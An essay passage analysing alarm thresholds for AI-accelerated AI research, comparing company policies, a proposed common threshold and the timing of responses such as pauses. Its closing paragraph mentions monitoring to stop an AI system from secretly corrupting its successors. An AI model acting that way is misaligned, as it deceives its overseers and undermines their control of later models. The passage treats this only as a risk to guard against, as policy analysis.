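Lowering the warning level would add only a limited amount of warning time. In the faster case, the pace triples in 6.3 months. With a three-month delay, an alarm that responded to the very start of the acceleration would leave just over three months before the pace tripled, and it would give many false alarms. Davidson therefore adds a test of what AI can do. A company might choose ten research tasks such that an AI could not plausibly triple the pace unless it could do at least five of them alone. A model that could do five would trigger a pause even if progress had not yet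 sped up. Such a test can give more warning because a model has its abilities before they affect later models.

### The companies' thresholds

Anthropic's July 2026 policy compares the current pace with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to AI research. In Cotra's paraphrase, the company reaches the threshold when it observes or expects a doubling plausibly caused by the automation of research.

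The April version instead required double the rate that Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, as quoted in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026). If progress ran at 1.4 times its old pace with AI but would have slowed to 0.7 times without it, Anthropic would meet the April threshold but not the July one. The July version is easier to check because outsiders can measure a past pace but can only guess what would have happened without AI.

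In an example that accompanied Anthropic's policy, computing power and algorithms each normally bring a threefold improvement a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two years' growth into one, an 81-fold increase. If computing power still grows only threefold, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which would normally take three years. Anthropic's threshold for overall progress can therefore correspond to Davidson's danger level for software, although the two use different comparison periods.

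The word "expect" could make up for this by letting a company meet the threshold before the pace has doubled. In the prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. A company that expects a doubling has already met it, so this wording implies that Anthropic did not yet expect one. METR had found it plausible that Anthropic met the threshold by July, and Cotra concluded in November that it had.

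Other companies' thresholds are higher or vaguer. OpenAI's April 2025 framework sets its threshold at a model that produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework refers to AI use that results in progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", but gives no number. The same speed-up could therefore require Anthropic to act while falling well below OpenAI's threshold, and Google DeepMind could argue that its own threshold had or had not been met.

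### A common threshold

Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum that all three companies could accept: AI progress at least five times as fast as its trend for at least three months. Outsiders could check for this by comparing a company's recent gain on a capability index with its gain over a fixed earlier period. The earlier period must stay fixed because, if the baseline kept rising with recent progress, the comparison might never show an acceleration.

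The proposal treats Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds as roughly equivalent. A year at twice the normal pace brings one extra year of progress. Three months at five times the normal pace also brings one extra year, because it produces 15 months of progress instead of three.

The rule was tested on Claude Mythos Preview, which did not cross the threshold. Anthropic's index rose from 145 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 161 for Mythos Preview, a gain of 16 points in 134 days. That is about 44 points a year, or 2.7 times the earlier trend of 16.4, but crossing the threshold would have required a gain of 30 points.

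Thresholds that represent equal amounts of extra progress are not equally good warnings. If the pace of progress doubles every 12 months, its three-month average will reach the common threshold of five times the trend about ten months after the pace passes three times the trend. If the pace doubles every four months, the delay will be more than four months. These figures understate the delay, because the common threshold measures overall progress and Davidson's danger level measures software. If algorithms normally account for half of progress and computing power stays on trend, algorithms have to improve nine times as fast as usual for overall progress to be five times as fast. Going from three to nine times the trend would take 19 months in the slower case and more than six in the faster one.

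Anterola and colleagues intend the rule as a minimum that companies may exceed. They accept that the rule is backward-looking, since a new model's score reflects research done before that model could help. It could still stop companies from competing to weaken their policies, but it would be a poor early warning.

Using release dates also lets companies stay below the threshold by delaying releases. If a new model has gained exactly enough in three months to reach five times the trend, waiting another month to release it would spread the same gain over four months, reducing the rate to 3.75 times the trend. Anterola and colleagues would prefer to use the date when a model becomes available inside the company, and suggest audits if companies delay releases for this reason.

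### Automatic rules and expert judgement

The Sahm rule was meant to start payments to households automatically, a purpose that favours speed over accuracy. If the rule had triggered payments during its false alarm of July 2024, the government would have wasted some money but done households little harm.

Expert committees make fewer mistakes of this kind but take longer. NBER's committee has taken 4 to 12 months to announce the start of a recession. If the pace of AI progress doubled every four months, it would be two to eight times as fast by the time a similar committee reported. But experts can notice when something other than faster progress has set off an alarm. For example, Epoch recently changed its index, which moved the scores of stronger models by about a point, and an automatic rule could have counted that as progress.

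Expert judgment depends heavily on who the experts are. Anthropic's policy leaves the company to judge whether AI plausibly caused a speed-up, although the answer affects its business. METR and Anthropic looked at much the same evidence in 2026, which METR summarised as "roughly two" and Anthropic as "not yet" two. An automatic rule would have settled that disagreement in advance if it had also specified the index, the baseline and how to treat uncertainty.

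A measured threshold can be combined with human judgment. Davidson proposes that a company pause, at least temporarily, once it has made three years' progress in 18 months, while it investigates whether AI was the cause and whether progress will slow down again. The measurement starts the response and people decide whether to continue it, so delay and disagreement prolong the precaution instead of postponing it. This suits responses that are easy to reverse, such as a short pause, which is easier to reverse than a missed acceleration.

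A rule also has to specify when the response ends. Forethought notes that during the COVID-19 pandemic, governments imposed restrictions when infections were high and largely dropped them when infections fell. It suggests that people might treat AI the same way, adding barriers when progress seems too fast and removing them when it seems slow. This could hold growth near a steady rate. But if detection took three months, each adjustment would respond to conditions from three months earlier, and the pace could swing widely.

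Competition makes any commitment to pause less credible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will host outside evaluators but will slow down only if the whole industry does. The company also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve recursive self-improvement. Davidson likewise allows a company to exceed its own speed limit if it would otherwise fall behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. If every company makes this exception, an alarm at one company may change very little. A common threshold would address the problem only if some authority could audit the companies and enforce the threshold.

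### Several alarms instead of one

A single alarm threshold is easy to understand and hard to ignore, but it makes too much depend on one number. A company at 1.97 has a strong incentive to argue that it has not reached 2. With several levels, each tied to a stronger response, a small error in the estimate matters less because it shifts a measure by a few weeks.

The costs of false alarms and misses are one reason to give each response its own level, and preparation time is another. If a response takes *P* months to put in place and detection takes *L* months, it will be ready before the pace reaches three times its old value only if the company starts when the pace is no higher than

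3 / 2^((P + L)/D)

times the old one. With a detection delay of three months, this gives:

| Time to prepare the response | Start by, if pace doubles every 12 months | Start by, if pace doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2.4 times the old pace | 1.5 times |
| 3 months | 2.1 times | 1.1 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | Before any acceleration |
| 12 months | 1.3 times | Before any acceleration |
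| 18 months | Before any acceleration | Before any acceleration |

The early levels are hard to use because they fall within the measurement error. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's true acceleration factor had been 1.3 or 3, so no current method could reliably tell a company that it had reached 1.3. An alarm at that level would often be false, so it could reasonably trigger only small steps, such as measuring more often or drafting an agreement with outside inspectors.

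The measures that take longest to build may be the most important. Davidson's list of protections begins with security strong enough to stop a government from stealing a company's models and monitoring good enough to keep an AI system from secretly corrupting its successors. If these take a year and a half to build, any alarm based on the pace of progress would come too late, even in the slower case. Companies would have to start building them while progress was still steady, and use the alarms only for decisions they can carry out within weeks.
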